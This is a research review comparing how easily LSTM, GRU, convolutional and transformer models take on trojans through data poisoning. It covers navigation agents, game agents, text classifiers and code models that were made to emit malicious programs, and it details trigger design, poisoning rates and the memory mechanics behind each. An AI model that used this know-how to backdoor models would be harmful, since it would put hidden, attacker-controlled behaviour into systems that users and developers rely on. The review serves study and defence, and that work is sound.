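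This attack takes far more control than poisoning a dataset. *UNIDOOR* (2025), a later study of trojans in agents, calls the method environment switching and notes that the attacker must control the victim's training schedule. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, concluded that a sequential model of this kind takes more effort to trojan than a classifier. But the extra effort comes from the task and the persistent effect, so it is little evidence that LSTMs themselves are harder to trojan. *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, for example, needed only a small share of poisoned examples.

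### Success rates with and without the trigger

Yang and colleagues tried several network sizes and managed to trojan most of them, although the trojaned agents took longer to train. They then compared a clean agent and a trojaned one in detail. Each had two LSTM layers, with 64 units in the first and 32 in the second.

On the training grid, 17×17 with 30 holes, the two agents' success rates without the trigger were 94.8% and 93.4%. The paper gives both figures for the trojaned agent, which must be a slip, because the passage compares that agent with the clean one. The higher figure probably belongs to the clean agent. On a 19×19 grid with 38 holes, which has almost the same density of holes, the clean agent succeeded 95.2% of the time and the trojaned agent 93.7%. With 1,000 trials per agent, the 1.4-point gap on the training grid could easily be chance.

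The table gives results for selected grids. Success means reaching the user's corner when there is no trigger and the attacker's corner when there is one.

| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Trojaned agent, no trigger | Trojaned agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11×11 | 11 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 90.6% |
| 11×11 | 22 | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
| 15×15 | 15 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
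| 19×19 | 38 | 95.2% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| 23×23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23×23 | 23 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 27×27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

The trojan was least reliable on the smallest grid, which was 7×7. Yang and colleagues suggested that the trip was too short for the LSTM's memory cells to settle at their new values after the trigger appeared. The density of holes may also have contributed, since holes covered 14% of this grid but 10% of the training grid, and the trojan worked on a 7×7 grid with no holes.

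On the largest grid, the trojan worked 99.6% of the time when the trigger appeared, but the agent failed about a fifth of the time when it didn't. The clean agent hardly ever failed there, so a user who tested the trojaned agent on large grids would have noticed a problem. If many of those failures were trips to the attacker's corner, the 99.6% figure overstates the trigger's effect, because the agent sometimes went there without it.

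On the empty 23×23 grid, the agent walked to the attacker's corner in all 1,000 trials, although there was no trigger. These failures are weaker evidence than 1,000 would normally be, because an empty grid is identical in every trial and the agent repeated one trip. But they show that the trojan could activate by accident. Yang and colleagues found other accidental activations, mostly on grids very different from the training grid. They thought that an attacker could reduce them by penalising the agent for switching goals without a trigger, but that the agent would then miss some real triggers.

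### What happened in the memory cells

To find out how the agent stored its goal, the researchers recorded its hidden and cell states on 27×27 grids with about 90 to 100 holes. They ran the clean and trojaned agents 350 times each in both environments, and the trigger always appeared at step 12 of the trojan environment. They then compared each unit's average value with and without the trigger.

Some units had an impulse response, meaning that their values changed sharply when the patch appeared and soon returned to normal. Others did not respond noticeably. Both patterns also occurred in the clean agent, which still went to the user's corner. An impulse response therefore shows only that the patch affected the unit, as any unusual input might.

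The trojaned agent also had units with a step response. Their values moved to a new level when the patch appeared and stayed outside the normal range for a long time. The researchers found no such units in the clean agent.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the units with lasting changes helped the agent choose a goal. They changed the values of some of these units by hand while the agent was navigating. The agent still avoided holes, but its destination switched from the user's corner to the attacker's, or back again. They saw something similar in other trojaned agents. The intervention shows that these units influenced the goal and had little to do with moving safely, which the recordings alone could not prove. The researchers reported no success rate for it, so it is hard to say how reliable it was.

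They conjectured that an LSTM stores long-term information in very few of its cells. This fits the results, but their agent had an unusually simple fact to store, since it only ever had two goals. They also expected a clean agent to need step responses in some mazes, for instance to remember that it was making a long U-turn out of a dead end. A step response is therefore not a sure sign of a trojan, which complicates their proposal to monitor the cells as a defence.

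### How long a cell can hold the trigger

The LSTM's equations show how a trigger that lasts one step can have such a long effect. Suppose the trigger writes a value of 1 into a cell, the input gate then stays closed, and the forget gate keeps the same value f. After n steps the cell contains

c = f^n

With f at 0.99, the value takes 69 steps to halve, and 37% of it is left after 100 steps. With f at 0.9, it halves in fewer than 7 steps.

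The navigation task needs less than 100 steps of memory. On a 27×27 grid, an agent that moves one square at a time has to climb 26 rows, so after a trigger at step 12 it has at least 14 steps left. A forget gate of 0.9 would leave 23% of the stored value after 14 steps, which might be enough. If detours lengthened the remaining trip to 30 steps, that gate would leave 4%, compared with 74% for a gate of 0.99.

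Each cell has its own forget gate, so one cell can keep the goal unchanged while others constantly update what they store about nearby holes. This may be why the researchers could change the goal without making the agent worse at navigating.

A cell can also refresh its value. If f is 0.9 and the input gate adds 0.1 at every step, a stored value of 1 stays at 1 indefinitely, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. This is possible because the gates and the new content depend on the previous hidden state, which depends on the cell. For example, the cell might add 0.1 only when its value is already high.

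But the gates that protect the stored goal can also corrupt it. A forget gate has a value of 0.99 when its weighted inputs add up to 4.6. If an unfamiliar view lowers the total to −2.2, the gate falls to 0.1 and the cell loses 90% of its value in one step, as much as it would lose in 229 steps at 0.99. An input gate that opens at the wrong moment can also write a goal into the cell when there has been no trigger.

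Yang and colleagues suspected that something like this caused the accidental switches. On the empty 23×23 grid, the cells that stored the goal left their normal range between steps 23 and 30, and in the plotted example, the value jumped at around step 24. In another run, a goal cell's value dropped at step 20, after the trigger had appeared, and the agent did not reach the attacker's corner. The researchers conjectured that the input gate had suddenly opened fully or the forget gate had fallen to a small value. The sudden jumps fit this explanation better than a slow leak, which would change the cell gradually, but they did not report measuring the gates.

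### Why a plain recurrent network finds this harder to learn

A plain recurrent network has no forget gate, but a unit with a weight of 2 on its previous state can still hold a value, as in the earlier example. Such a unit has the rule

h_t = tanh(2h_(t-1) + x_t)

When the input x is 0, the unit has two stable values, about +0.96 and −0.96. A value that starts near one of them moves closer to it at each step, so the unit can store one bit, such as which of two corners to head for.

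Suppose the unit is at −0.96 and the trigger provides an input of 4 for one step. The new value is tanh(−1.92 + 4), or about 0.97, and the unit then settles at +0.96. A weaker input of 1 would only raise it to −0.72, and it would return to −0.96 over the next few steps. Small disturbances therefore have no lasting effect on the unit, while the trigger's effect lasts for the whole episode. This makes the unit a more stable memory than an LSTM cell with a forget gate of 0.99, whose value slowly fades.

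The difficulty is in learning such weights, because the error signal tends to shrink as training passes it back from the end of the trip to the trigger. At each step, training multiplies the signal by the slope of the update rule, which measures how much a small change in the old state alters the new one. For this unit the slope is

2(1 − h_t²)

The slope is about 0.17 at either stable value. After ten steps there, the signal has shrunk to about one sixty-millionth of its original size, so training gets practically no information about whether the trigger should have flipped the unit. This is the vanishing gradient problem. Near h = 0 the slope is almost 2, so the signal roughly doubles at each step spent there.

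Making the memory more stable makes this worse. A unit that returns to its stored value after a small disturbance resists noise, but it also has difficulty learning, because small changes in its earlier state have little effect on its current state, and the error signal measures that effect.

The LSTM avoids much of the problem. Along the direct path from one cell state to the next, the slope equals the forget gate's value, f. With f at 0.99, 37% of the error signal remains after 100 steps, as does 37% of the stored value. Error also travels through the gates, but the direct path alone gives training a usable signal.

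Vanishing gradients therefore hinder an attacker who relies on training and wants a long delay between the trigger and its effect. They hardly matter if the trigger comes just before the output, and not at all if the attacker edits the weights directly. Starting training on small grids, as Yang and colleagues did, should also make a long delay easier to learn, because the agent can first learn to respond to the patch over a few steps, then extend that response to longer trips.

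### Later trojans in LSTM agents

In the grid experiments, the attacker could place a patch directly in the agent's view. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, studied two-player games between simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants", where the attacker controls only the opponent. Their trigger was the opponent standing still for a short time. They first trained an agent to lose as fast as possible, then wrote a program that played to win until the trigger appeared and to lose afterwards. They then trained a two-layer LSTM to imitate this program. The program used a variable to record whether the trigger had appeared, which the LSTM had to learn to track in its own memory.

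When the trigger appeared, the LSTM's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points across four games. In one race between humanoids, it fell from 47.1% to 9.9%, but the agent's loss rate also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%, because most races now ended in a tie. The agent won less often without losing more often, so it had only partly learned the behaviour that the attackers designed.

They wanted the agent to lose quickly because they doubted it would remember the trigger for long. They wrote that an LSTM remembers for longer than a plain recurrent network, but that its memory still fades and lasts at most hundreds of steps. In the race between ants, the trojaned agent won 40.9% of games after a 5-step trigger and 5.0% after a 100-step trigger. This difference is not clear evidence of a weak memory, because a longer trigger is also easier to detect and leaves the agent less time to forget it.

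An attacker can also spread the trigger itself over time. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a study of defences for agents, calls these triggers sequential, as opposed to instant triggers, which fit in a single observation. An agent needs some form of memory even to recognise a sequential trigger, because no single observation contains all of it.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used sequential triggers against an agent that assigned computing jobs to ten machines in a simulated data centre. The agent had two LSTM layers of 64 units. The trigger was a pattern in the differences between four to six successive observations. After each complete pattern, the attackers reversed the reward for a set number of steps, so the agent learned to make bad assignments for that long and then return to normal. On average, the attack worked 97.5%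 of the time, and the agent kept 97.8% of its normal performance when there was no trigger.

The agent learned when to stop as well as when to start. Yu and colleagues mostly limited both the trigger and its effect to ten steps or fewer, because they expected longer memories to need more units and more training. They also tried an effect lasting 42 steps. Their most complicated trigger contained an if-then rule and was slow to learn. Training converged better with 128 units or four layers, and adding layers helped more than adding units. This suggests that an LSTM's ability to learn a sequential trigger easily depends partly on its size.

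These studies used LSTMs for their memory, and none trained another architecture on the same trojan. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), a study of how to detect trojaned game agents, for example, gave every trojaned agent an LSTM for "attack efficacy and stealth", while many of its benign agents had ordinary layers with no memory. The large number of trojaned LSTM agents therefore mostly reflects what attackers needed for this type of trojan.

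### Evidence on GRUs and plain recurrent networks

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a simpler relative of the LSTM. It has no separate cell state and protects its hidden state directly:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_(t-1) + z_t ⊙ n_t

Here n_t is new content and z_t is a gate between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − z_t acts as the forget gate, so a GRU with z_t at 0.01 keeps its old value for as long as an LSTM with a forget gate of 0.99. A GRU should therefore hold a trojan about as well as an LSTM.

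The clearest evidence that a GRU can retain a trigger comes from Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*. They attacked teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft by retraining one agent per team. Each agent's network contained a GRU layer of 64 units. The trigger was a sequence of moves by a nearby enemy unit, spread over four or five steps, and the harmful behaviour lasted for the next 20 or 40 steps. In the examples they describe, the trojaned agent left the battle and lured its teammates into bad positions.

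On one map, clean teams trained with a standard algorithm won 95.6% of their games. A team with the trojaned agent won 93.7% of games without the trigger and 3.1% with it. Across three maps and three training algorithms, the trigger reduced the win rate by 81% to 100% of its original value. Fang and colleagues call this reduction the attack success rate, but it measures damage to the team, so it can't be compared with the share of images that a classifier mislabels. Only 2% to 5% of the training episodes contained the trigger, so trojaning a recurrent agent doesn't always require as large a share as Yang and colleagues used.

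The agent may not have relied only on the GRU's memory after the trigger. Once it has walked away from the battle, its unusual position is also a clue that the attack has begun. It still needed some memory to recognise the sequence of moves.

*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (2022) also provides indirect evidence from text. It trained clean and trojaned text classifiers by attaching a linear layer, an LSTM or a GRU to BERT, a large pretrained language model. BERT processed the text first, so it may have detected the trigger itself and left the GRU little to do.

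There appears to be no direct evidence on whether plain recurrent networks are vulnerable to trojans. None of the trojaned agents described here is known to have used the simple tanh rule, and published attacks on such networks are hard to find. That doesn't show they are resistant, because gated networks had replaced them in most applications before research on trojans began, and attackers therefore had little reason to try. If the argument about vanishing gradients is right, a long-lasting trojan would be hard to train into a plain network, but this needs testing, ideally by repeating the grid experiment with both plain and gated units.

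### Recurrent agents and an agent with a short memory

*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what a recurrent memory contributes. The researchers attacked agents that use a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to different actions. Of these agents, DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer carry a recurrent state from step to step. TD-MPC2 has no such state and plans each action from a short window of recent observations.

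The trigger was a magenta ball placed in a simulated scene and visible for about 16% of each episode. The attackers wanted the agent to carry out one fixed action both while the ball was visible and afterwards. They altered only the world model and left the part of the agent that chooses actions unchanged. The table shows, for two movement tasks, the average distance between the agent's action and the one the attackers wanted, where zero is a perfect match.

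| Agent | Ball visible | After the ball has gone | Untrojaned agent, after the ball has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 (recurrent) | 0.030 | 0.138 | 0.961 |
| R2-Dreamer (recurrent) | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.945 |
| TD-MPC2 (short window) | 0.217 | 0.866 | 0.880 |

The recurrent agents kept doing what the attackers wanted after the ball had gone, while TD-MPC2 went almost completely back to normal. Its trojan did work while the ball was visible. On one task, the ball reduced TD-MPC2's performance by 99.8% when visible throughout the episode, but by only 18% when visible briefly in the middle.

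The comparison is not entirely fair. The attackers trained the recurrent agents to continue for up to eight steps after the ball disappeared, but trained TD-MPC2 to continue for only two. TD-MPC2 also chooses actions by comparing many possible plans, while the others have a network that outputs an action directly. Either difference could account for some of the gap. The short window is still the most likely main cause, and it is the one Huang and colleagues propose.

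They also tested whether a recurrent state is enough to make a trojan persist. For DreamerV3 on one task, they removed the training that rewarded the attacker's action after the ball had gone. The agent's distance from that action was only 0.018 while the ball was visible but rose to 0.80 afterwards, compared with 0.008 afterwards under the full method. A recurrent agent can therefore have a trojan that works only while the trigger is present, like the one in an image classifier. With the full method, the agent kept taking the attacker's action for the rest of the episode on this task, far beyond the eight steps covered in training.

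## Text classifiers: trojans in LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers

Researchers have more choice of architecture with text classifiers than with the trojaned agents, which needed a memory. A convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer (the architecture of most large language models) can each sort film reviews into positive and negative, and a researcher can train all three on the same poisoned reviews. Several groups have made such comparisons, though most compared an LSTM with a transformer and left out the convolutional network.

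### A trigger sentence in film reviews

In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen used 20,000 reviews of fewer than 500 words from a public collection of IMDB film reviews, half for training and half for testing. Their classifier was a bidirectional LSTM with 128 units. A bidirectional LSTM combines one LSTM that reads the text forwards with another that reads it backwards, and passes the final state of each to the output layer.

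The attackers inserted a trigger sentence into negative reviews and changed the labels to positive. The shortest trigger was "I watched this 3D movie". The ten-word version also mentioned friends and a day of the week, and the 15-word version added a cinema. They put the trigger at a random position in each review, even in the middle of another sentence, so that the trojan would work wherever they later placed it. For each trigger and poisoning rate, they repeated the experiment five times and averaged the success rate on 300 triggered reviews.

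| Poisoning rate | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 1% | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 2% | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 3% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

The trojaned networks had clean accuracies of 83.5% to 84.4%, compared with 84.5% for an unpoisoned network. Poisoning 50 reviews out of 10,000 had a large effect, even allowing for a probable floor of around 15%.

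At low poisoning rates, longer triggers worked better. This may be because an LSTM reads a 15-word sentence in 15 steps and can add to the same memory cell at each step, so a long trigger can leave a larger trace than a short one.

But a convolutional network would probably show the same effect. A filter five words wide fits inside a five-word trigger in one position and inside a 15-word trigger in eleven. Larger patches also helped attacks on convolutional image networks. Dai and Chen used only one sentence of each length, so the longer triggers may have worked better partly because of the particular words they added.

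The same method worked on other kinds of text. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) describes 24 trojaned LSTMs trained on four text datasets, with poisoning rates high enough for the attacks to succeed at least 90% of the time.

In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already trojaned both an LSTM and a convolutional network in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many participants train a shared network on their own data and send the resulting changes to a server, which combines them. The LSTM predicted the next word as a user typed, and after the attack it completed the trigger sentence with the attacker's chosen last word. The convolutional network gave the attacker's label to images with certain features. A malicious participant alters the weights it submits as well as its training data,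 so these results are weak evidence of how easily data poisoning alone would work. The two networks also did different tasks, so the results don't allow a fair comparison of their vulnerability.

### How each architecture can find a trigger

TextCNN, a common convolutional text classifier, applies maximum pooling over the whole text, so a filter that matches the trigger has the same effect wherever the trigger is.

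An LSTM has to carry information about the trigger to the end of the text. A bidirectional LSTM reads towards both ends, so it can carry that information to the nearer one. If the trigger is at a random place in a 240-word review, the nearer end is 60 words away on average. The middle is the hardest place, because the trigger is then 120 words from either end.

A transformer uses attention, which lets it draw on any word directly. It gives every word a score for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

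weight of word i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + ... + e^(s_n))

Here s_i is the score of word i and n is the number of words. Suppose a trigger word scores 8 in a 240-word review and the other 239 words score 0. Since e^8 is about 2,981, the trigger's weight is 2,981 / (2,981 + 239), or 93%. The network combines the words in proportion to these weights, so the trigger dominates the result. Distance has no effect unless the scores depend on it.

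A transformer calculates attention many times over, in units called attention heads. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) found that some heads in trojaned transformers shift their attention to the trigger when it is present. In one example, a head put most of its weight on the word "brilliant" in a clean review, but on the trigger word "entirely" when the review contained it. Removing such heads made the network more accurate on triggered text, so they probably helped to activate the trojan. Lyu also found that rewarding a network during training for attending to the trigger made almost every attack more successful.

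All three architectures can therefore detect a trigger anywhere in a text, but the LSTM should be the most sensitive to the trigger's position. *BadNL* (2020), a study of different kinds of text trigger, provides some evidence. In one experiment, the attackers changed one to three characters in one word of an IMDB review and trained an LSTM at a poisoning rate of 10%. With the trigger at the end of the review, the attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time, however many characters they changed. When they changed only one character, the success rate was 89.5% with the trigger at the start and 71.8% with it in the middle, but when they changed three, position made little difference.

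The high success rate at the end fits a fading memory. But if the LSTM read only forwards, a fading memory would make the rate lowest at the start, not in the middle. With two changed characters the order was different, at 90.8% for the start and 93.1% for the middle, so some of the variation may be chance.

The same kind of trigger worked 100% of the time in all three positions on BERT, a pretrained transformer. But the researchers tested BERT on single sentences and the LSTM on much longer reviews, so the results don't show whether the trigger would work as well on BERT in a long text.

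A difference between datasets can look like a difference between architectures, as another of the study's triggers shows. When the attackers rewrote a sentence in the passive voice as the trigger, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on BERT and 94.1% on the LSTM. But passive sentences were rarer in BERT's data, appearing in 0.7% of the clean texts, compared with 3.0% of the LSTM's. *BadNL* attributes the gap in success to this difference in the data, because each clean text with a passive sentence and an ordinary label weakens the link between the trigger and the target class.

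### A small LSTM beside pretrained transformers

Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, trained several architectures on the same poisoned reviews. The trojan was meant to bias the models so that they would classify a review as negative if it contained a phrase such as "He is a powerful actor". They tested an LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with a different training procedure. They also tested Doc2Vec, an older method that turns a whole document into one list of numbers, and combined it with simple classifiers such as logistic regression and naive Bayes.

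The table gives the share of positive IMDB reviews that each classifier labelled negative once they contained the phrase.

| Poisoning rate | Doc2Vec, logistic regression | Doc2Vec, naive Bayes | LSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 3% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 42.4% | 21.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 75.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
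| 15% | 100% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The difference was larger on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of single sentences from film reviews. BERT and RoBERTa reached 100% at every poisoning rate from 1% to 15%, while the LSTM stayed at 0%. Yavuz and Gursoy concluded that modern and complex models were the most vulnerable, followed by LSTMs and then Doc2Vec.

The experiment can't separate the effect of recurrence from the effects of model size and pretraining. The LSTM had 32 units and started with random weights, whereas BERT and RoBERTa had 110 million and 125 million weights and were already pretrained on text. The LSTM was also less accurate without poisoning. It classified 79.2% of SST sentences correctly, compared with 91.9% for BERT and 92.8% for RoBERTa.

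The results at low poisoning rates also seem unstable. At a 1% poisoning rate on IMDB, the attack success rate was 100% for BERT and 0% for RoBERTa, although their architectures are nearly identical. The test set seems to have been tiny, since almost all the published success rates are multiples of 1/33. If it contained 33 reviews, a result of 0% is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. This is still far from 100%, so the gaps are real for those particular networks, but another training run might have produced a different pattern.

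The choice of phrase probably also made the attack on the LSTM less effective. "Powerful" is normally praise and occurs 980 times in the IMDB collection, so the network had to learn to treat it as negative only in this phrase. The researchers tried three other adjectives at a poisoning rate of 5%. The attack on the LSTM succeeded no more than 12% of the time with "strong", which occurs 1,681 times, but 100% of the time with "capable" (433 occurrences), "vigorous" (18) and the original "powerful". The attacks on BERT and RoBERTa succeeded 100% of the time with all four words. Using a rarer word also helped the attack on Doc2Vec with logistic regression, which succeeded 42.4% of the time with "powerful" and 100% with "vigorous".

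On SST, the LSTM appears to have kept treating the phrase as praise. It was wrong about a fifth of the time on clean sentences, so it should have labelled some positive sentences negative even without a trojan. Yet it labelled none of the triggered ones negative, though this may be because the researchers had first excluded sentences that it got wrong.

Dai and Chen's attack on an LSTM trained on IMDB reviews worked between 82.0% and 95.5% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, compared with 0% for the attack on the 32-unit LSTM. Their network was larger and used pretrained word vectors, and their trigger was neutral in sentiment. Such choices evidently matter a great deal within a single architecture.

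### Larger LSTMs and less obvious triggers

*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT with a large bidirectional LSTM that had two layers of 1,024 units. The main trigger was a sentence structure beginning with a subordinate clause, and the researchers rewrote sentences to fit it. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". This particular structure, as a parser classified it, made up only 0.01% of the SST training data. Researchers still use the attack to test defences for language models, as in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025).

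The researchers also tried inserting rare words or a fixed sentence, and ran all three attacks on film reviews, offensive posts and news articles. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the attacks on the LSTM succeeded 93.1% to 100% of the time. Success rates on BERT were equal or higher in all nine comparisons, but by at most six percentage points. The film reviews came from a version of SST, on which the three attacks on the LSTM succeeded 93.1%, 94.1% and 98.8% of the time. So the 0% success rate that Yavuz and Gursoy found on similar sentences does not apply to LSTMs in general.

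Qi and colleagues thought BERT was more vulnerable than the LSTM to the sentence-structure trigger because it was better at learning grammar. To test this, they froze each network and trained a small classifier on its output to tell rewritten sentences from ordinary ones. The classifier was right 78.4% of the time with the LSTM and 96.6% with BERT. They suggested that more powerful models might generally be more susceptible because they learn all kinds of features more easily.

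This is plausible, but the test supports it less strongly than it appears to. The frozen networks seem to have been the trojaned ones, since one was a BERT model that the researchers had poisoned and then trained further on clean data. A network with an effective trojan already responds to the rewritten structure, so the classifier's accuracy may reflect the trojan as much as any ability to recognise grammar that the network had before it was poisoned.

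A later comparison contradicts the ranking. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (2023) used an LSTM of the same size and tested five triggers at a poisoning rate of about 15%. Three were inserted words, an inserted sentence and the unusual sentence structure. For the other two, the attackers translated texts into Chinese and back, or had ChatGPT rewrite them. No particular word or structure marks a text poisoned in these two ways, so the network has to learn the general style of the translator or chatbot. Each cell of the table gives the LSTM's success rate, then BERT's. The column headings give the average length of a text.

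| Trigger | SST (19 words) | Amazon reviews (79 words) | Yelp reviews (136 words) | IMDB reviews (231 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 99.5% / 100% | 99.3% / 100% | 99.0% / 99.9% | 98.5% / 100% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.7% / 100% | 99.0% / 100% | 99.2% / 99.6% | 96.2% / 99.4% |
| Sentence structure | 99.7% / 97.6% | 51.9% / 43.7% | 50.0% / 42.6% | 58.3% / 58.2% |
| Translation and back | 97.5% / 83.8% | 87.9% / 98.1% | 94.2% / 98.6% | 94.2% / 98.7% |
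| ChatGPT's rewriting | 98.5% / 90.2% | 91.9% / 99.4% | 93.9% / 99.5% | 92.5% / 99.5% |

BERT was slightly more vulnerable than the LSTM to triggers made of inserted words and sentences. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the LSTM was at least as vulnerable as BERT, though this attack worked badly on both networks when the texts were long. With translated and rewritten texts, the LSTM was easier to trojan on short sentences, and BERT was easier to trojan on longer reviews.

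The results on long reviews fit the idea that an LSTM has trouble with evidence spread over many words, while attention can combine it directly. The results on short sentences are harder to explain. One possibility is that BERT was better at recognising their sentiment. A negative sentence is still negative after ChatGPT has rewritten it, and a network that detects this should be harder to train to give the false label. The attack reduced BERT's clean accuracy on SST from 91.9% to 86.4%, which suggests that the poisoned labels interfered with what it had learned about sentiment. The LSTM also started from a higher error rate, misclassifying 23% of SST sentences without poisoning, compared with 8% for BERT.

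The two studies disagree about which model is more vulnerable to the sentence-structure trigger on SST. Qi and colleagues found BERT more vulnerable, at 98.2% to the LSTM's 93.1%, while *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* found the LSTM more vulnerable, at 99.7% to BERT's 97.6%. Both studies used the same trigger and the same size of LSTM, but Qi and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, whereas the later study trained its LSTM for 50 and BERT for 13. The extra training may well have given the LSTM time to learn the structure. If so, the ranking depended on the training schedule as well as the architecture.

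Both studies also used such high poisoning rates that many attacks had close to 100% success, which left little room to see differences between architectures. *BadNL* tested lower rates on BERT and reports that fixed triggers reached 100% success at a poisoning rate of 2%, while three less obvious kinds of trigger needed 3% to 6% to reach 90%. It did not repeat this test on its LSTM.

### Convolutional networks for text and source code

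The claim being examined is about convolutional networks, so the most useful test would be to train a convolutional network and an LSTM on the same texts with the same trigger. None of the text comparisons above did this, but other studies provide some indirect evidence.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, trojaned both BERT and TextCNN with a sentence that Dai and Chen had used. It worked on BERT between 97.7% and 100% of the time across four datasets. For TextCNN, they reported only that their defence reduced the success rate by 69.6 percentage points for the sentence and 80.9 for rare words. The attacks must have succeeded at least that often before the defence, so TextCNN could hold the trojan, but the sentence's original success rate could have been anywhere from about 70% to 100%.

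They also found that hiding suspicious words from TextCNN reduced its clean accuracy by about ten points, far more than for BERT, and inferred that TextCNN's predictions often depended on a single word. They suggested this was because TextCNN represents a word by the same numbers in every context, while BERT adjusts them to the surrounding text. A network that relies on single words should learn a one-word trigger easily. But an LSTM can also start from fixed word vectors, so convolution may not be the cause of this reliance.

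Research on computer code provides actual success rates for TextCNN. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022) attacked networks that check or repair programs. TextCNN checked code for defects, and an LSTM performed clone detection, which means deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The researchers also trained CodeBERT, a relative of BERT that learned from a large collection of code, on both tasks.

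Triggers are harder to disguise in code than in reviews, because a stray word usually stops a program from compiling. The researchers therefore renamed variables or functions, replaced a number with a calculation, or added a line that had no effect. They also had a language model write a different snippet for each program, so that no fixed text would reveal the trigger. For comparison, they inserted a meaningless word. They poisoned about 2% of the training data and averaged the results of three runs.

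| Trigger | TextCNN, defects | CodeBERT, defects | LSTM, clones | CodeBERT, clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless word | 79.5% | 72.3% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Changed name | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Number as a calculation | 94.3% | 94.1% | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| Line with no effect | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Generated snippet | 89.4% | 98.3% | 93.0% | 97.3% |

The TextCNN and LSTM columns cannot fairly be compared with each other, because the tasks and data differ, but each can be compared with CodeBERT on the same task. With the three fixed triggers that allow the code to compile, both smaller networks were within two points of CodeBERT. With the generated snippets, TextCNN was nearly nine points below CodeBERT and the LSTM about four. TextCNN was clearly easier to trojan than CodeBERT only with the meaningless word, where the gap was about seven points.

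The success rate in this study counts only programs that the poisoned network classified outside the target class without the trigger, so ordinary mistakes do not inflate it as they do in the film-review experiments. The defect task has a different weakness, because clean accuracy on its two classes was only 60.2% for TextCNN and 63.1% for CodeBERT. Neither network had learned much about defects, so the trigger had little genuine evidence to outweigh.

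Researchers are still studying backdoor attacks on code models. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), for example, deals with triggers that change how a program is written without changing what it does.

### How much pretraining explains

BERT, RoBERTa and CodeBERT were pretrained on a large body of text or code before the researchers trained them on the task. This could make a trojan easier to insert, because a pretrained network can already recognise many words, phrases and styles, and may only need to learn to associate one of them with the target class. A network with random initial weights must also learn to recognise the trigger from the same few poisoned examples.

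Pretraining could also work against the attacker. A pretrained network starts with better representations of what texts mean, which give it more evidence against a false label. The reversal on short sentences in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* might be an example. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the trigger, because a rare word hardly conflicts with anything the network has learned, while a translated review still expresses its original opinion.

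The code study comes closest to separating the effect of pretraining from that of architecture. On a third task, the repair of faulty code, it compared CodeBERT with a transformer that started from random weights. The trojan was meant to make each network write a malicious program instead of the corrected one. Across the five triggers, the attack succeeded 99.5% to 100% of the time on the transformer without pretraining and 95.0% to 100% of the time on CodeBERT. At this poisoning rate, a transformer did not need pretraining to be highly vulnerable. Because the attack was nearly always successful on both networks, the results do not show whether pretraining would help an attacker who had far fewer poisoned examples.

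The LSTMs in these experiments also differed in size. Even with word vectors of 300 numbers, the recurrent layer of Yavuz and Gursoy's 32-unit network would have only about 43,000 weights and biases. The recurrent layers in *Hidden Killer* had about 36 million, more than 800 times as many, if each direction had 1,024 units. The larger network learned trojans on short film-review sentences, but the smaller one learned none. The triggers and training differed too, so size is not the only possible explanation, but the two results make it hard to attribute the smaller network's resistance to recurrence.

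A cleaner experiment would attack a transformer and an LSTM of similar size twice, first with both trained from random weights and then with both pretrained on the same text. Adding a convolutional network of that size would also test the original claim. None of these studies included this experiment. It would be expensive and have little practical benefit, since hardly anyone now chooses a large LSTM for text.

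Someone who downloads a trojaned network may also train it further. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* tested how well a trojan in BERT survives three more epochs of training on clean data. On SST, the rare-word trigger still worked 100% of the time and the fixed-sentence trigger 99.8%. The success rate fell from 97.6% to 82.1% for the sentence-structure trigger, from 90.2% to 56.1% for ChatGPT's rewriting, and from 83.8% to 46.8% for translation.

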